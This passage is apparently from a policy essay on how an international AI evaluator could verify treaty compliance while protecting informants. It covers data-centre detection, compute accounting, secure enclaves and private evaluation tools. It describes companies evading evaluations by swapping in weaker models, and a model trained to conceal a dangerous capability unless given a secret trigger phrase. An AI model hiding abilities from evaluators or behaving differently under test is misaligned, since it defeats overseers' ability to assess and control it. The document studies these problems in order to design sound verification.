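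Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese officials question researchers, but would allow each researcher's own government to supervise the interview. Supervision protects the researcher from bullying by foreign interrogators, but an engineer who wanted to mention Hall 4 might have to do so in front of a Chinese official. Scher and colleagues' draft would also place American and Chinese auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations. An auditor might notice undeclared work without a tip, but he would be working for a rival government, much as UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors did.

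Baker and colleagues think the human layers are the most ready because they need no new technology. They expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as designing tamper-proof enclosures and checking that software ran as claimed. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely first on informants.

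## Whether an AI evaluator could hide where a tip came from

A government might tell an AI evaluator about a hidden data centre, a forbidden training run in a declared one, or something a known model can do that its maker denies. As with nuclear intelligence, sharing a tip is worthwhile only if the evaluator can keep it secret, check it, act on it without revealing it, and convince other states of the result. How well the evaluator could do this depends mostly on what the tip is about.

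### A hidden data centre

The 2,000 undeclared chips in Hall 4 make the AI tip most like a nuclear one, because inspectors have a building to visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a state could find such a place without its owner's help, including satellite and infrared images, electricity records, customs data, payments for chips, and insiders. Any of these could have led inspectors to a very large data centre, so a visit would tell the security police little about the tip's source.

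*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably spot a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment, once it reaches about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the 2,000 chips in Hall 4 need about 2 megawatts, which a busy factory might use anyway. The security police can work this out too, so they will think a satellite unlikely and look harder at the people who have been inside the hall. A small site is therefore harder to find and also more dangerous to inform on.

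Chip records could give inspectors another reason to ask questions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had found the buildings that house only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres. An evaluator that tracked chips could ask a company what had become of 2,000 of them without needing a tip. But a chip register gives only an owner's name and perhaps a last known address, so inspectors who walked straight from the factory gate to Hall 4 would still show that somebody had told them more.

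Once inside, the inspectors could count the chips and copy the serial numbers, and a board member from Ghana could judge that evidence for himself. If the chips have gone, the inspectors are worse off than they would be at a nuclear or chemical site, because computing leaves no comparable residue. At Turquzabad, uranium particles were still on the ground months after the containers had left, and at Ltamenah, impurities in the sarin pointed to Syria's stockpile. At eight chips to a server, Hall 4 holds 250 servers, which a few lorries could take away overnight. The heavy cables and cooling pipes would probably stay behind, like the concrete bases under the centrifuges. From the cables and pipes, inspectors could tell that somebody had planned to do a great deal of computing there, but not what it was for.

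### A forbidden training run

Suppose instead that the chips are in a declared data centre, and its owner is secretly training a model larger than the treaty allows. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centres and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Once the building is declared, satellite images would reveal little new. The tip would more likely come from an employee, an intercepted message or an intruder in the company's network.

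An evaluator could check the tip against a data centre's records. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that keep a register of everything their chips do. The evaluator reruns some of the listed jobs to see whether the results match, then works out whether the chips had enough time left over for a forbidden run. Rerunning the jobs requires a computer centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

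The accounts would also have to be very accurate. In a month, 10,000 H100s working at half their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴, is about 8 per cent of that. If the evaluator can estimate the chips' real speed only to within 10 per cent, a forbidden run could fall within the margin of error. An owner could also spread the run over several smaller centres.

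A tip would save much of this work by identifying the job that the owner has entered under a false description. The evaluator can also hide the tip by including that job in its regular sample. Suppose the register lists 400 jobs a month and the evaluator reruns 20, including the suspect one. The owner knows that any job had a 5 per cent chance of selection, so a single catch could plausibly be luck. If three tips led to three false jobs in three successive months, the chance of catching them all by luck would be 1 in 8,000, and the owner would start looking for an informant. Rerunning half the jobs would raise that chance to 1 in 8, but it would take ten times as many reruns.

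The finding would rest on the owner's register and on a rerun that other governments' scientists could repeat, so it wouldn't depend on the informant. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do such accounting confidentially, although much of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

### An ability that a company hasn't disclosed

A tip about a model's abilities is the least like a nuclear tip. Suppose a company says that its model can't break into the control systems of power stations, and a foreign government learns that it can. If the model is public, the government could have tried it, as the American testing institute did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, so there is no source to protect. The difficult case is a version that the company keeps to itself, because the government has then probably heard from an insider or broken into the company's network to read its test results or steal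 a copy of the model. Perhaps only a few dozen people have seen those results, whereas four hundred may work around Hall 4.

A tip about an AI model is easier to corroborate than one in any nuclear case. An evaluator with the right model can give it the relevant task a hundred times and record the results, and scientists from Ghana, Estonia or China can repeat the test. The results would still be valid if the CIA disowned its tip the next day. Laboratories can also share a swab from Turquzabad, but inspectors can no longer take new samples of the yard as it was before Iran cleared it.

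The evaluator also has a better way to hide its interest than inspectors do. It can mix ten questions about power stations with 2,000 on other subjects and give them all to every company's model. Inspectors have far fewer visits among which to hide one prompted by a tip. UNMOVIC reached 411 sites in almost four months.

Hiding the source of a tip depends on the company not reading the evaluator's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluators commonly test a private model over a connection the company runs. The evaluators have only the company's word that it isn't recording their questions. A question about one make of turbine controller could reveal as much about the tip as an inspector's request to see the storeroom.

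The company could also hand over a different model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Its cars recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their pollution controls properly only then. An AI company would not need to build in a way to detect tests, because it usually knows when one is happening and still controls the model. It could substitute a weaker version before the first question, without any lorry movements that a satellite could photograph.

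A poor score is weak evidence that the ability doesn't exist, because the company may have altered the model or the questions may have been bad. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of testing models was still in its early stages. A government that sends a tip runs the same risk that the Western powers faced at Barzah, where an inspection that found nothing would have looked like proof of innocence.

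### Few experts and two powers

An evaluator needs experts to judge whether a tip makes technical sense, and many of them work or have worked for the companies being tested. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a model's owner often knows best how to test it. UNSCOM had similar trouble finding weapons experts, but it could borrow them from many governments. In AI, a specialist who reads a tip about a laboratory in Beijing may well have studied with its source.

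The list of governments likely to have supplied a tip is even shorter. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and those two governments have the strongest reasons to spy on each other's companies. If a tip concerns a Chinese model, China's obvious guess is that it came from the United States. China would still guess that even if the evaluator kept the supplier's name secret and ran a test that any government's tip could have prompted.

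This needn't be fatal, because which government supplied a tip is often the least important secret. The three governments that exposed Qom identified themselves but refused to say how they knew. An evaluator could accept that everyone will suspect Washington and concentrate on protecting the engineer. Japan or Britain might benefit, since the Americans would be blamed for tips those countries supplied. A tip about a third country is also easier to disguise, because either power could have supplied it.

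The damage to the evaluator's credibility is harder to avoid. China would see every investigation of a Chinese company as an American choice, and the United States would see investigations of American companies as China's choice. Repeating the test shows whether a particular finding is true, but not why the evaluator was looking there. A fixed timetable would address that suspicion better, because neither country would choose the targets if the evaluator tested every large model from both twice a year. Nobody can schedule inspections of hidden data centres, so the complaint would be harder to answer there.

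### Tools that keep a test private

Researchers have built several methods for testing a model without showing the questions to the model's owner or giving the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They wanted to protect trade secrets and to stop companies from training models on the test questions. These methods protect the contents of a test or a model, but none was designed to hide where a tip came from.

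One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The computer's chip produces a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The company and the evaluator both check the fingerprint. Then the company sends in its model, the evaluator sends in its questions, and only the agreed results come out.

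Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version around Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the slowdown came from running the model on general-purpose processors, and the paper expected suitable AI chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The system also ties each result to a fingerprint of the model and publishes it in a log, so a user can check that the model in service is the one that took the test. This would make a Volkswagen-style substitution much harder.

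*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with a commercial model. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluators supplied prompts that no model had seen before from AILuminate, a safety test covering subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The test ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content. An earlier trial, in 2024, used GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of test data.

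That is real progress, though Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used or how the model scored. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google. The evaluators accepted the closed code and Google's verification, but a Chinese evaluator testing an American model might not. The protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not conspiring, which is less reassuring to Beijing if both are American. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

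The company can't read the evaluator's questions, which helps protect an informant, but it still knows who is testing and when. Each side must also approve the other's code before it runs, although either can redact parts of it. If the evaluator books an enclave only when it has a tip, the company can infer from the booking that there was a tip.

Cryptography can do some of this without anyone having to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could publish a fingerprint of its model and then prove that a particular answer came from that model, while keeping the weights secret. But Bucknall and colleagues found that two recent proposals of this kind assume the company can see the whole audit. Other methods also hide the question, by computing on data that no single party can read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private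 Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for one such method on a small model, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours.

A neutral organisation that saw everything and disclosed only the result would solve the problem too, if both sides trusted it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to an AI system. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data safely, but the business doesn't want to show anyone its code. They agree on an AI model, the exact question and the permitted answers. The AI reads the code, answers only YES or NO, and retains nothing.

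The CIA could give a go-between like this the engineer's full report, the company could give it internal test results, and it would answer only whether the two agreed. Nobody at the evaluator would have to read the report. But the company would have to agree to the question, so it would learn what the CIA suspected and could leave out the incriminating results. Other governments would also get only a YES that they couldn't check, which brings back the problem of findings based on withheld evidence.

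Even one-word answers can reveal a source if there are enough of them. The answers to nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the engineer's report would be enough to pick out one of 400 employees, so the go-between would have to answer one question and then shut down.

The evaluator would also have to be accurate. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. When the model called a solution correct, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the correct solutions. The model is now old, and they noted that it did better at writing ordinary code to check the answer.

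Duddu and He built a working version with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one H100. In a test with private documents, two of the three undefended models disclosed protected details every time they were asked hostile questions. After extra training, and with other models checking and rewriting the answers, the rate fell to between 1 and 3 per cent, which is still high if a disclosed detail could get someone arrested. The document's owner must also mark in advance what is sensitive. The owner would mark the engineer's name, but might not think to mark the date of a meeting that only six people attended.

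| Tool | What it hides | What the company can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The questions from the company, and the weights from the evaluator | Who is testing, when, and the code it has approved |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights from the evaluator | The questions, in the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined |
| AI go-between | Each side's documents from the other | The agreed question, and that somebody has something to compare |

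The enclave does the most to hide where a tip came from, though only indirectly, by letting the evaluator ask about power stations without the company noticing. It works best when the test would have happened even without the tip.

### From a tip to a published result

In this invented case, an evaluator tests every large model in its member states each spring and autumn. It uses enclaves and asks every model the same 2,000 questions. The engineer now works for a Chinese AI company. In June he tells the CIA that the company's newest model can take over the control systems of power stations, which the company has denied. Forty people at the company know about this capability.

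1. The CIA writes a sanitised tip, which mentions the model and power stations but not the forty people or the month. Chinese hackers could read it at the evaluator. Under a rule like Article X's, they wouldn't need to, because the evaluator would have to send it to Beijing.
2. One officer receives the tip and asks a specialist whether such an ability is plausible. He doesn't show her the tip, but she may guess why he is asking, and she may have friends at the company.
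3. The evaluator needs ten tasks about power stations. If its question bank already contains them, nothing need change. If not, it should add them along with new questions on several other subjects, because the staff who write them will notice a sudden interest in one.
4. It waits for the autumn round. A special test in July would direct the security police to people who had learned of the ability in June. Waiting costs four months, during which the company may use the model or sell it.
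5. The company sends its model to the enclave, which checks the fingerprint against the version in service. The company can't read the questions, but it may learn something from how long the answers take. The model itself may be good at breaking into computers, so the tip must not be on any machine connected to the test.
6. The evaluator scores the answers. Suppose a model without the ability would complete each task one time in twenty, and a model with it six times in ten. If the evaluator looks for at least four successes in ten, it will catch the capable model about 95 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect the other about once in a thousand. Those figures assume that success at one task doesn't affect the next.
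7. It runs a second test to make sure. A test devoted entirely to power stations would show the company what it had found, so it should retest a few other surprising results from several companies in the same week.
8. It tells the company and asks for an explanation. The company now knows the subject and will wonder who talked, but it also knows that every other company answered the same questions.
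9. It publishes the scores for all the models, and lets scientists from other countries repeat the tasks in an enclave. The report needn't mention a tip. An American minister who boasts that his government knew in June would undo much of this work.

The forty people are fairly safe, because a routine test explains the finding. They would be much less safe if the company had trained the model to hide the ability unless a request began with a certain phrase, and only nine of them knew the phrase. Without it, the model would fail all ten tasks. The evaluator could put the phrase into the enclave, where the company couldn't read it. But once the evaluator published a high score, the company would realise that it must have had the phrase.

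Brief extra training might bring out the ability without the phrase, and the evaluator could apply the same training to every model it tests. If that worked, the evaluator could attribute its finding to routine testing. If it didn't, publishing the finding would lead the police to nine people, including the engineer.
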